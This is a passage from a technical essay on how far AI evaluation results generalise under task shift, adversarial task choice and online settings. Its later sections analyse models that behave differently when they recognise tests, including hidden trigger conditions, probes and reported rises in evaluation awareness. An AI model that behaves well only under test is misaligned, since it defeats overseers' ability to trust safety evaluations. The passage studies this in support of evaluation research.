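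Testing deployment tasks would provide that information, but it would also make the correction unnecessary. To rule out, with 95% confidence, a shift in which 10% of deployment tasks are of a new kind that the model always fails, the developer would need the model to pass all 29 of 29 randomly drawn deployment tasks. But those results would already show, with the same confidence, that the model fails on at most 10% of deployment tasks, so the developer wouldn't need its original suites for this guarantee.

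The dissimilarity measures are therefore useful mainly when knowledge about them comes from somewhere other than scored tasks.

| Approach | What someone has to supply | Possible outside source |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, KL divergence or log-likelihood ratio | How often each kind of task occurs in both environments | Usage logs |
| Weighted conformal prediction | How fast results drift | Records of earlier deployments |
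| Dependent tasks | Which tasks are related | Knowledge of who wrote them and from what material |
| Drifting environments | Assurance that the next change is like earlier ones | A schedule of planned changes to software or guidelines |
| Smoothness | A description of tasks and a value of L | Medical or engineering knowledge |
| Domain adaptation | A limit on λ | A person or system already known to do well on both tasks |

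The approach in the last row can be practical for decisions with clear answers. If a reference system is wrong on at most 1% of the hospital's patients, and the developer's model disagrees with it on 3%, the model is wrong on at most 4%. The developer needs only unlabelled records to measure the disagreement. The 1% bound has to come from checking the reference system at this hospital or one just like it.

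Usage logs can do even more. Barber and colleagues describe an earlier method by Tibshirani and others that reweights past data to match a known change in the mix of cases, and the same idea works for average risk. Suppose the logs of a customer-service company show that 60% of its requests are complaints, 37% concern contracts and 3% are something else. The developer's model has a risk of 5% on complaints and 3% on contracts. Even if it fails on everything else, the company's average risk is at most

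$$0.60\times 5\%+0.37\times 3\%+0.03\times 100\%\approx 7.1\%.$$

Two suites are enough for this guarantee because the logs show the mix of tasks, which would otherwise have to be estimated from a sample of tasks. The guarantee also requires the company's complaints and contracts to resemble those in the suites, so that the measured risks apply. The company could lower the limit to about 4.2% by blocking all other requests, if a filter could recognise them reliably. For the hospital, the same calculation gives a limit of 100%, because all its requests fall under "something else".

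## What survives when an adversary chooses the tasks?

The customer-service company's logs come mostly from customers who want an answer, so they are a poor guide to the requests of someone who wants the model to fail, such as a fraudster looking for the kind of complaint that gets an undeserved refund. In *adversarial task shift*, such an adversary chooses how the deployment environment differs from the evaluation environment. How much an evaluator can still guarantee depends on what the adversary can do. The weakest adversary can only change how often existing tasks come up.

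### Changing the mix of tasks

Suppose an adversary can make any task up to B times as common as it was in the evaluation environment Q, but cannot add tasks that Q lacks. A fraudster with many accounts could do this by flooding the company with one kind of complaint. The adversary does the most damage by multiplying the probability of the worst 1/B share of tasks by B, which leaves no probability for the others. The resulting average risk, taken over only that worst share, is called the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR.

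To see that the adversary can't do any better, write $(x)_+$ for x if x is positive and for 0 otherwise. For every environment Q′ that the adversary can reach, and every number s,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q'}[R]\;\le\;s+\mathbb{E}_{Q'}[(R-s)_+]\;\le\;s+B\,\mathbb{E}_{Q}[(R-s)_+].$$

The second step holds because no task becomes more than B times as common. The right-hand side is smallest, and equals the CVaR, when s is the risk threshold for the worst 1/B share of tasks.

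For example, suppose ten equally likely tasks make up the whole environment. The model's risk is 2% on nine of them and 30% on the tenth, so the mean is 4.8%. With B = 5, the worst fifth consists of the bad task and one of the good ones, and their average is 16%. The formula gives the same answer for s = 2%, since 2% + 5 × 2.8% = 16%. With B = 10, the adversary can send nothing but the worst task, and the average risk is 30%. (Adding the total variation distance, which can reach 0.8 for B = 5, would give a limit of 84.8%, because that correction also allows for new tasks on which the model always fails.)

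The company may be able to enforce a value of B. If it can recognise a kind of request, it could pass any requests beyond five times that kind's usual share to its staff.

The figure of 16% assumes that the ten tasks are the whole environment. If they are only a random sample from it, the estimate for the worst fifth uses only two tasks and can be far too low. In the 100-task environment from the first section, ninety tasks have a risk of 1%, nine have 20% and one has 90%, so the true average over the worst fifth is 14%. In 35% of evaluations, all ten random draws are tasks with a 1% risk, so the estimate is 1%.

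After ten perfect results, the evaluator can't rule out at 95% confidence that the model always fails on just under 26% of tasks. An adversary could make those tasks B times as common, so a valid limit on average risk has to be B times as large.

| B | Average over the worst 1/B share, if the ten tasks are the whole environment | 95% limit after ten perfect tasks drawn at random | Perfect tasks needed for a limit of 10% |
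|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 26% | 29 |
| 2 | 7.6% | 52% | 59 |
| 5 | 16% | 100% | 149 |
| 10 | 30% | 100% | 299 |

With B = 5, ten random tasks therefore give no guarantee, even if the model performs perfectly on all of them. The number of tasks needed grows roughly in proportion to B.

### Quantiles instead of tail averages

*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* trains models to minimise a quantile of their risk across tasks, such as the level that 90% of tasks do not exceed. In the example with ten tasks, the 90% quantile is 2%, and it would still be 2% if the model always failed on the tenth task. A limit on the quantile is therefore weak protection against an adversary who can change the mix of tasks. If the evaluator knows only that 90% of tasks have a risk of at most 2%, an adversary with B = 5 might be able to raise the average risk to 51%.

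The method has to estimate the upper end of the risk distribution from the training tasks. It smooths the observed risks into a curve whose tail extends beyond the largest of them, to allow for new tasks with higher risk. The amount of smoothing determines how heavy the tail is, and a handful of tasks is too few to check whether that amount is right. In the paper's convergence theorem, more items per task reduce the error in the estimated risk, but only more tasks reduce the error in the quantile's level.

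The experiments with many sources of data are encouraging. In one, a model trained on pictures from 243 cameras had to recognise animals in pictures from 48 others. Compared with ordinary training, training for the 90% quantile lowered the loss at that quantile from 2.73 to 1.81 and the loss on the worst camera from 5.25 to 4.48. These losses have no upper limit, so they aren't failure rates. For five other datasets, the paper reports only average accuracy, because each has just four or six sources, too few to compare tails meaningfully. A developer with five suites would also have too few for that comparison.

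### Choosing from a known list of environments

Now suppose the adversary can pick any environment from a list that the evaluator also has. The adversary may also know the model and every evaluation result. The evaluator then needs estimates that are accurate for all the environments at once, so that they hold whichever one the adversary picks. Wu and colleagues worked out how many test items this takes. In their theory, an environment is a distribution over items, such as the mix of cases at one clinic. In this part, m is the number of environments, not the number of items per task.

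If the environments have nothing in common, the evaluator has to test each one. Wu and colleagues prove that estimating the risk in each of $m$ environments to within $\varepsilon$ can take on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$ trials. In their proof, each environment contains a single item, and a coin toss decides whether the model's failure rate on it is $\tfrac12+2\varepsilon$ or $\tfrac12-2\varepsilon$ (60% or 40% for $\varepsilon = 0.05$). Telling these rates apart takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ trials, and trials in one environment provide no information about the others. If the evaluator runs far fewer than $m/\varepsilon^2$ trials in total, at least one environment gets too few.

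An evaluator who only wants to know the worst risk on the list still has to examine all m environments, because any of them could be the worst.

Clinics usually do have cases in common, and then one result can count towards many estimates. Wu and colleagues measure the overlap with the *χ² radius* of the list,

$$V=\inf_q\max_i \chi^2(p_i\,\|\,q),\qquad \chi^2(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_z q(z)\left(\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}-1\right)^2,$$

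where $p_i(z)$ is the probability of item z in environment i, and q is a single distribution from which the evaluator draws all test items. V is small if some q resembles every environment on the list. It is 0 if the environments are identical and m − 1 if no two of them share an item.

The evaluation then works as follows.

1. Draw n items from q and run the model once on each.
2. For environment i, multiply the loss on each item z by $p_i(z)/q(z)$. Items that are more common in that environment than in q count for more, and the average of the weighted losses has the right expected value.
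3. Split the weighted losses into equal blocks, average each block, and take the median of these averages. A few items with very large weights can ruin a plain average, but they can spoil only a few blocks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other environments, using the same n results.

With probability at least 1 − δ, all m estimates are within ε of the truth if n is at least a constant times

$$\frac{(1+V)\,\ln(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

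So 1 + V roughly replaces the number of environments. Suppose there are 40 kinds of case, and each of 1,000 clinics sees its own selection of 20, all equally often. If the evaluator draws from all 40 kinds equally, each result counts double for the clinics that see that kind and not at all for the rest. The χ² divergence is then 1 for every clinic, so 1 + V is at most 2, whereas it would be 1,000 if the clinics had no cases in common.

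In this example no weight exceeds 2, so the evaluator can skip the medians and use Hoeffding's inequality. The table shows how many items the evaluator then needs for the estimates at every clinic to be within five percentage points, with 95% confidence.

| Clinics | Items if no cases are shared | Items if each clinic sees half of a common pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 million | 8,500 |
| 1 million | 3.5 billion | 14,000 |

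With overlap, a thousand times as many clinics require only about 65% more items. Wu and colleagues prove that for certain lists the number of items must grow at least in proportion to ln m, even when V is at most 1.

The method can even cover infinitely many environments, if each is close to at least one member of a finite set of them. Wu and colleagues give the example of a form with k boxes, each ticked independently with the same unknown probability. Every probability from 0 to 1 is a separate environment, but the number of items needed grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt k$.

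It is still unknown whether V is always the right measure of difficulty. Wu and colleagues prove that evaluation must get harder as V grows, but only when no environment gives much more weight than q to very rare items. Without this condition, V can be misleading. Suppose a kind of case has probability 0.5% in an environment but only about one in eight million under q. These cases alone make the χ² divergence about 200, although ignoring them entirely would change the risk by at most half a percentage point.

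A more serious limitation is that the evaluator must know the family of environments. Computing the weights $p_i(z)/q(z)$ requires the probability of each item in each environment, which Wu and colleagues assume the evaluator knows exactly. If an adversary can send a 41st kind of case, the estimates don't cover it. The developer of the five suites has no list of environments that includes the hospital, so it can't use this method, however many items it tests.

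### Picking a single input

All the guarantees so far concern averages over many items, so they help little against an adversary who needs only one failure. The evaluator would have to count the inputs on which the model fails, and ideally show there are none. Wu and colleagues prove that testing can't do this in general, even for very simple models.

Their models are Boolean circuits, networks of elementary logic gates that read n bits and output a 1 or a 0. An output of 1 stands for a failure on that input. (Here n is the number of bits.) The evaluator can run the model on any T inputs, choosing each one in light of the earlier answers, but can't look inside. The theorem states that if

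$$T\,(2M+1)\;\le\;2^{\,n-2},$$

then no evaluator can estimate the number of failing inputs to within M, with a success probability of at least 2/3, for every circuit up to a given size. The size limit can be small, since it only has to be at least a fixed multiple of n.

The proof uses a model chosen by a coin toss. On heads, the model never fails. On tails, it fails on $2M + 1$ consecutive inputs, starting at a random place in the numerically ordered list of all $2^n$ inputs. The $T$ tested inputs include at least one of these failures with probability at most $T(2M+1)/2^n$, which is at most 1/4. So even on tails, the evaluator sees no failures with probability at least 3/4.

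After a clean record, any estimate of M or less is too low by more than M if the interval exists, and any estimate above M is too high by more than M if the model is perfect. Every estimate is therefore wrong in one of the two cases, so the evaluator errs with a total probability of at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, which is more than the 1/3 that the theorem would have to allow.

A 64-bit input, the length of eight ordinary characters, has about 18 billion billion possible values. Suppose the evaluator tests a billion of them and finds no failure. The theorem applies for M up to 2.3 billion, so the hidden interval can contain 4.6 billion failing inputs. If the evaluator claimed that at most two billion inputs fail, the claim would be false for such a model in at least three out of four evaluations. Ruling out even one failing input would take more than $2^{62}$ tests, or 146 years at a billion tests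 per second.

The model's failure rate is nevertheless tiny, about one in four billion. If the billion tests were random, passing them all shows with 95% confidence that the average failure rate is at most three in a billion, which would satisfy almost any ordinary user. But it gives almost no assurance against an adversary who knows where the interval is.

An adversary who can only query the model has to search for the interval where it fails, just as the evaluator does, and a billion queries would find it at most a quarter of the time. But an adversary who planted the failures, or who has a copy of the weights to study, may not need to search. There may also be many adversaries with years to try, and they need to succeed only once.

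It's natural to object that training would hardly produce a model that is perfect except on one arbitrary interval. The theorem doesn't claim that it would. It shows that the reason for dismissing such a model has to come from knowledge about training or from inspecting the model, because the test results are identical. Nor does it help to know that the model is simple. The circuit in the proof only has to compare its input with the two ends of the interval, and anyone could write down both ends in 128 bits, far fewer than the billion answers the evaluator has collected. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks, including the transformers behind language models, but they haven't proved them. (A model that recognises tests can also choose its own moment to fail, which is a separate problem.)

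Some kinds of structure do make certification possible. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which check whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. If a model's failures follow a parity function that checks at least one bit, flipping any one of the checked bits always turns a failure into a success or the reverse, so the model fails on exactly half of all inputs. Five random tests would all miss these failures with probability 1 in 32, so five clean results show with 95% confidence that a model of this type never fails.

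Five tests are enough here, though a billion were not enough before, because any model in the class that is ever wrong is wrong often. To certify a language model this way, an evaluator would need a similar fact about language models, for example that any model that fails on one discharge letter also fails on many others. Nobody has established such a fact, and the evaluation itself can't establish it.

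### Picking tasks one after another

An adversary may also watch how the developer responds and choose each task accordingly. *Online learning*, a branch of learning theory, provides guarantees for this situation without assuming anything about how the tasks arise.

Suppose a developer has N prompts and must choose one for each of T tasks in turn. After each task, it learns what loss every prompt would have had. The developer's *regret* is its total loss minus that of the single prompt with the lowest total loss. It can keep the regret small by giving each prompt the weight $e^{-\eta L_i}$, where $L_i$ is the prompt's total loss so far and η is a positive number, and picking a prompt at random with probability proportional to its weight.

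The proof follows the sum of the weights. It starts at N, and it can never fall below the weight of the best prompt. By Hoeffding's lemma, each task multiplies the sum by at most $e^{-\eta \ell_t+\eta^2/8}$, where $\ell_t$ is the developer's expected loss on that task. Combining these facts and taking logarithms gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t-\min_i L_i\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}\;=\;\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}\qquad\text{for }\eta=\sqrt{\frac{8\ln N}{T}} .$$

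Hoeffding's lemma requires randomness, which here comes from the developer drawing the prompt at random. The adversary can choose any tasks, as long as it picks each one before learning which prompt will be drawn.

With ten prompts and 1,000 tasks, the developer's average loss is at most 3.4 percentage points above that of the best prompt. With five tasks, the limit is 48 points. This gap, called regret, can be zero even when the model works badly. If the adversary finds tasks on which every prompt fails 60% of the time, the developer has zero regret but also fails 60% of the time.

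Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adapted conformal prediction to a setting where the data may change in any way. Their method can set limits for a sequence of tasks, provided that the evaluator learns the model's actual risk on each task before setting the next limit. Let α be the share of limits that may turn out too low, say 10%. The evaluator keeps a working value $\alpha_t$, which starts at α, and uses the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of earlier risks as the limit for task t. It then updates

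$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the limit was too low and 0 if it held, and γ is a small step size. A limit that fails makes the next ones more cautious, and a limit that holds makes them slightly less so.

The guarantee has a very short proof. If $\alpha_t$ drops below 0, the method sets the limit at 100%, which can't fail, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. If it goes above 1, the method sets a limit that is certain to fail, so $\alpha_t$ falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. But the total change in $\alpha_t$ is γ times the sum of all the differences α − err, so this sum can't grow without limit. Dividing by γT gives

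$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\;\le\;\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

Since the proof uses no probabilities, the result holds for any sequence of tasks, including one that an adversary designed. But the guarantee is weak until there are many tasks. With α = 10% and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès use in their experiments, the share of failed limits after T tasks is within 181/T of 10%. That is 18 percentage points after 1,000 tasks and 1.8 after 10,000. For fewer than about 200 tasks, the bound allows every limit to fail. A larger step size tightens the bound, but it makes the limits swing more widely.

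The method did well on real data that changed abruptly. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the daily volatility of share prices, with a target of 90% coverage. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the adaptive version stayed close to this target during the 2008 financial crisis, while a version with a fixed α failed.

Neither regret bounds nor adaptive conformal inference guarantees anything about the next task. Suppose an adversary can always find a task whose risk is above the current limit. With the settings above, the first 23 limits would all fail before $\alpha_t$ dropped below 0 and the method set the limit to 100%. After that, about one limit in ten would fail, as intended, but the adversary could make those failures happen on the tasks that matter most. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the adaptive method's guarantee as weaker than the usual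 one because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data.

Long-run coverage is such a weak guarantee that an evaluator can achieve it without looking at any data. Setting a limit of 100% for nine of every ten tasks and an impossible limit below 0% for the tenth gives exactly 90% coverage. Gibbs and Candès' method is more useful because it learns from the results, but both methods meet the guarantee.

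### Training for the worst task

A developer can train a model to improve its worst-case performance as well as measure it. *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2020) does this for MAML, a popular meta-learning method that looks for a starting point from which a model can learn a new task in one or a few training steps. The usual version of MAML minimises the average loss over the training tasks, so it can neglect rare or hard ones. The task-robust version minimises the largest loss instead, by training on weighted tasks and raising the weights of those on which the model does badly.

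Their theorem on new tasks covers any task that is a mixture of the training tasks. If a share $a_i$ of the new task's items comes from training task i, which has risk $R_i$, then the new task's risk is the weighted average $\sum_i a_i R_i$, which can't exceed the largest $R_i$. The theorem's bound also allows for the limited number of items per task and the range of models training could have produced.

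The second allowance isn't necessary if the developer fixed the model before the evaluation. Suppose each of the ten suites has 1,000 items and the failure rates of 2% and 30% are measured values. With 95% confidence, the model's risk is then at most about 35% on every mixture of the ten tasks, even one chosen by an adversary. This guarantee doesn't require a task environment or a minimum number of tasks. It doesn't apply to the hospital, because discharge letters aren't a mixture of the ten tasks.

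Collins and colleagues tested their method on Omniglot, treating each alphabet as a task. They trained on 25 alphabets and tested on 20 others. The model saw one example each of 20 characters and then had to tell the characters apart.

| Accuracy | MAML | Training for the worst task |
|---|---|---|
| Worst training alphabet | 33.9% | 82.4% |
| Worst new alphabet | 49.7% | 58.4% |
| Average over new alphabets | 67.6% | 74.3% |

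The new method was also better on average, which is surprising because it was designed to improve the worst case. This is probably because ordinary MAML was trained on large alphabets far more often, since they contain many more sets of 20 characters, and so it learned little about small ones. The imbalance was smaller when each task had only five characters to tell apart. In that setting, average accuracy on new alphabets was almost equal, at 93.5% for MAML and 93.1% for the new method, while worst-case accuracy rose from 82.5% to 85.3% with the new method.

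The model's accuracy was 82.4% on the worst training alphabet but only 58.4% on the worst new one. A new alphabet isn't a mixture of the training alphabets, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model will do as well on it. Training for the worst known task did improve accuracy on unknown tasks in these experiments, but this is a measured result, not a consequence of the theorem.

### Refusing to answer

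A model that must answer every request can't have a guarantee against arbitrary inputs, because an adversary who finds one input it gets wrong can keep submitting it. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) therefore lets the model abstain. The learner gets n yes-or-no questions with correct answers as training examples. An adversary who knows everything about the trained classifier then picks n test examples. The learner sees all the test examples at once, without their answers, and decides which to answer and which to reject.

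In a simple case, each example is a number, and the correct answer is "yes" between two unknown points and "no" everywhere else. If the training examples show "yes" from 3 to 5 and "no" at 1 and 8, the learner can safely answer "yes" from 3 to 5, and "no" up to 1 and from 8 upwards. If it declines to answer for numbers between 1 and 3 or between 5 and 8, it makes no mistakes, whatever numbers the adversary picks.

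If all the training examples are "no", any gap between them could still contain a range of "yes". The learner can't reject every gap, because it would then reject nearly all ordinary examples too. It rejects only the gaps that contain suspiciously many test examples, and it needs to see the test examples together to find them.

The general algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class of rules that the learner can search:

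1. Train a classifier h that agrees with all the training answers.
2. Search the class for another rule that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test examples not yet rejected.
3. Reject every example on which the two disagree, and return to step 2. Stop when no such rule remains.

The algorithm works because the correct rule is in the class. If h were wrong on many of the accepted test examples, the correct rule would be a candidate in step 2, so the algorithm wouldn't have stopped. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it rejects few new examples from the same source.

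With probability at least 1 − δ, two shares are both at most

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta ,$$

whatever the adversary does. They are the share of test examples that the learner answers wrongly, and the share of ordinary examples that it rejects. The number d is the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. It is 2 for the intervals in the example above.

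For d = 10, ε\* is 17% with 10,000 examples and 2% with a million. The rate in ordinary learning theory is much faster, d/n instead of $\sqrt{d/n}$ up to logarithmic factors, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable here for some classes. The bound would be vacuous for large neural networks because their VC dimension is enormous.

Goldwasser and colleagues bound the share of test examples the learner rejects by ε\* plus the share the adversary altered, so the learner may reject every example if the adversary altered them all. Their error guarantee also counts mistakes as a share of all test examples, not of those answered. If the learner rejects 95% of the examples and answers 2% of the total wrongly, 40% of its answers are wrong.

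The guarantee also requires the correct answers to follow the same rule in training and deployment, and this rule must belong to the known class. A hospital with different guidelines would break the first condition. If even the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of cases, no method can in general push errors and rejections below the order of $\sqrt\eta$, which is 10% when η is 1%. The learner must also wait for a whole batch. Goldwasser and colleagues note that even intervals cannot be learned against an adversary when examples arrive one at a time and need immediate answers.

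Abstention can help with the hidden interval of failures that testing alone couldn't find. Suppose a developer knows that any failing inputs form an interval, and has tested the model on a million random inputs. An adversary who knows the interval fills a batch of a million requests with inputs from it. Rejectron would detect that many requests fall into a gap between the tested inputs and reject them. For intervals and a million examples, ε\* is about 0.9%, so the guarantee still allows around 9,000 failures and doesn't protect against an adversary who needs only one.

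## What if the model behaves differently when tested?

The guarantees so far assume that a model's risk on a task is the same during a test as after release. A model that can recognise tests may instead have two risks on a task t, $R_{\text{test}}(t)$ when the situation looks like a test and $R_{\text{use}}(t)$ when it looks like ordinary use. An evaluation measures $R_{\text{test}}(t)$, but the hospital needs to know $R_{\text{use}}(t)$.

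Choosing the tasks at random doesn't protect against a model that behaves differently when tested. If the model passes twenty tasks drawn at random from the list of forty, the limit of four failures holds only under test conditions, and the model could still fail all forty in deployment.

In ordinary task shift, the content of the work differs, so a developer can reduce the shift by testing on the hospital's own records. That may not be enough when a model behaves differently under test, because the same record can look like a test in a suite and like real use in a ward. For example, a suite might ask for answers in a format that only a grading program would need. The model's behaviour can be better or worse in tests than in deployment. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because it recognises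 that a simulation has no consequences.

### A condition that tests rarely meet

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses models whose behaviour depends on a hidden condition. The condition holds for at most a share ε of evaluation items and at least a share δ of deployment items. (In this section, ε and δ are these shares, not error margins or confidence levels.) The model behaves exactly like a safe one unless the condition holds, in which case its expected loss differs from the safe model's by L. The condition could be that the input doesn't look like a test, but the theory also covers innocent conditions, such as snow for a self-driving car tested mostly in dry weather.

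Suppose an evaluator draws m items at random from the evaluation distribution and estimates the deployment risk. For either the safe model or the conditional one, the expected error is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m .$$

To see why, suppose a coin toss decides which of the two models the evaluator gets. With probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, no item meets the condition. Both models then give the same results, so the evaluator must report the same estimate for both. The models' true risks differ by at least δL, so the two errors add up to at least δL. Averaged over the coin toss, the error is at least $(\delta L/2)(1-\varepsilon)^m$. This is twice Srivastava's bound, because the published proof counts only estimates on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two risks.

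Suppose the condition holds for one in 100,000 test items but one in five deployment items, and the model fails exactly when it holds. Then ε = 0.00001, δ = 0.2 and L = 1.

| Test items | Chance that at least one meets the condition | Srivastava's lower bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.045 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.018 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 0.000002 |

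With 10,000 items, the evaluator will probably see no failures. The true risk is then either 0% or 20%, and the best the evaluator can do is guess 10%, which is off by 10 percentage points either way.

The lower rows of the table overstate what a real evaluator could do, because the evaluator in the proof knows that there are only two possible models and what their deployment risks are. A real evaluator who met the condition once in 300,000 items would see a single failure and, without knowing that the condition is common in deployment, would probably report a failure rate of 0.0003%. If the model recognises every test, ε is 0 and no number of items lowers the bound.

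### How far the argument reaches

This worst-case result, from a single-author preprint, shows that test results alone can't rule out hidden conditions of this kind, much as a record with no failures can't rule out a hidden interval of failing inputs. Srivastava acknowledges that the result doesn't imply that typical trained models have such conditions.

The bound also assumes that the evaluator draws items from a fixed distribution. An *adaptive* evaluator chooses each item in light of earlier answers and may search for the condition. To prevent such a search from succeeding, Srivastava spreads the condition at random over all possible inputs, so that every query meets it with probability ε, however the evaluator chooses. But this makes the condition equally rare in deployment, as Srivastava concedes. The lower bound becomes $(\varepsilon L/4)(1-m\varepsilon)$, or about 0.000002 for 10,000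 items, roughly 20,000 times smaller than 0.045.

Srivastava uses *trapdoor one-way functions* to make the condition common in deployment but unfindable for an adaptive evaluator. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Whoever deploys the model holds the key and can always produce inputs that meet the condition. Cryptographers widely assume that such functions exist, but nobody has proved it. The theorem fails if the evaluator can compute the function in the easy direction.

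The cryptography may be unnecessary. The hidden-interval proof by Wu and colleagues needs no unproven assumption, and someone who knows the interval can also trigger a failure every time. Either way, the adaptive result covers a model that shares a secret with whoever deploys it. The simpler bound for random items is closer to the developer's problem, because the developer's suites are fixed and a model could learn to recognise them without anyone's help.

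### Does access to the model's internals remove the barrier?

Srivastava argues that it does, if the evaluator has a good enough *probe*, a program that reads a model's internal activity and guesses whether the condition holds. Let $\alpha_1$ be the share of cases with the condition that the probe flags, and $\alpha_0$ the share of cases without it that the probe correctly leaves alone. The probe's quality is $\gamma=\alpha_0+\alpha_1-1$, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a useless one. If the probe flags a share q of deployment inputs, the condition's true share is

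$$p=\frac{q-(1-\alpha_0)}{\gamma}.$$

For example, a probe that is right 90% of the time, both when the condition holds and when it doesn't, has γ = 0.8. If it flags 26% of the hospital's letters, the condition holds for 20% of them, and this estimate doesn't require anyone to judge the letters' quality.

The paper's next step, turning this share into a risk, doesn't work. It depends on the model's loss when the condition holds, which Srivastava estimates from evaluation items. For an error of at most five points with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 62,000 evaluation items and as many deployment items. On average, fewer than one of those evaluation items would meet the condition. The correction formula would then return roughly the safe model's loss, so the estimated deployment risk would be close to zero instead of 20%. The proof that the correction is unbiased also contains an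 algebraic mistake.

A probe can still support a weaker claim. If the evaluator assumes that the model always fails when the condition holds, the deployment risk is at most the measured risk plus 20 percentage points. But this bound depends on knowing the probe's accuracy in deployment. If the probe catches only 50% of cases with the condition instead of 90%, it flags 18% of letters, and the formula gives an estimate of 10% for the share of letters with the condition, which is half the true share.

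Evidence is mixed on whether probes can detect that a model recognises a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* found that simple probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts inside Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the same in six open models. However, *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* varied format separately from purpose and found that probes mostly responded to the structured layout of benchmarks and didn't carry over to free-form prompts. Such a probe could look accurate in validation but be nearly useless on free-form deployment prompts, such as a doctor's hurried request.

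To measure a probe's accuracy, researchers need cases where they know whether the model recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to provide this label for each prompt through a marker. Researchers can use the labels to check a probe fairly on that model, but the probe's accuracy could differ on an ordinary commercial model.

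### What a model cannot tell apart

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, starts from the simpler principle that a model can't respond differently to inputs it can't tell apart. Mahran's *partition* divides all possible inputs into cells, where inputs share a cell if the model can't tell them apart. The model's output can depend only on which cell the input is in. A gap between $R_{\text{test}}$ and $R_{\text{use}}$ on the same work therefore requires the model to perceive some difference between the two situations. The same is true of Srivastava's hidden condition. The converse doesn't hold, since a model may perceive a difference and ignore it.

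Mahran notes that any system that can repeat its input word for word distinguishes that input from all others, so for a language model nearly every prompt would have a cell to itself. But telling two prompts apart is easier than telling which one is a test. If test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, no prompt is evidence of either. More generally, the argument for total variation distance also applies to prompts, so a model's average risk can differ between tests and use by at most that distance between the distributions of its full inputs in the two settings.

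When these distributions are equal, ε equals δ. Srivastava's bound for 10,000 items then falls from 0.045 to less than 0.00001, whatever the shared value of ε and δ.

Mahran proves that a developer can't show from behaviour alone that a model is unable to recognise its tests, unless the model cooperates. A model that can perceive a distinction can act exactly like one that can't, so a test can reveal this ability but can't rule it out. If a model says that a test suite doesn't look artificial, its answer is evidence only to someone who already trusts it. The theorem shows that such imitation is possible, not that any model does it. It also treats perception as all or nothing, whereas a real model may be 70% sure that it is in a test.

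### Evidence that models notice tests

In September 2025, OpenAI and the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research reported that stated awareness of tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. According to Li and colleagues, the safety report Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (its *system card*) describes a rise from 20% to 80% over training.

More recent system cards mostly continue this trend. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model states such awareness significantly more often than earlier models. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, notes a similar rise over Opus 4.7 and Mythos, although one of Anthropic's measurements pointed the other way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by contrast, found that Beam mentioned tests about as often in most safety evaluations as in deployment traffic. It adds that a model's silence isn't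 evidence that it is unaware.

Researchers can also ask models directly whether a transcript comes from a test. Li and colleagues had 12 models classify transcripts from a collection of 746, some from evaluations and some from ordinary use. They measured success by *AUROC*, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random transcript from ordinary use. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

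These scores show how large a gap in behaviour the models could produce. Let J be the largest difference, at any cut-off, between the share of tests flagged as tests and the share of ordinary transcripts flagged as tests. The AUROC can then be at most $1-(1-J)^2/2$, so an AUROC of 0.89 requires J to be at least 0.53, and 0.76 requires at least 0.31. The strongest of these models can therefore tell tests from ordinary use well enough to fail 53 percentage points more often in the ordinary transcripts than in the tests. Nobody has observed such a gap. The models classified whole transcripts when asked to, and while working they might not consider whether they are being tested. They might also be able to classify transcripts better than these scores indicate.

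Whether a model recognises a test can also depend on the question it is asked. GPT-5.4 nearly always classified transcripts of software tasks from SWE-bench and office tasks from GDPval as tests when Li and colleagues asked about their origin, but almost never when they asked about the motivation behind the same transcripts.

### Evidence that models act on it

Models can behave differently when they know they are being tested. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), which measured how far models' own values biased their answers, then added a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation. With the note, the models mentioned tests more often and the measured bias fell greatly. This also suggests that the models had not fully recognised the original prompts as tests, since the note would otherwise have changed little.

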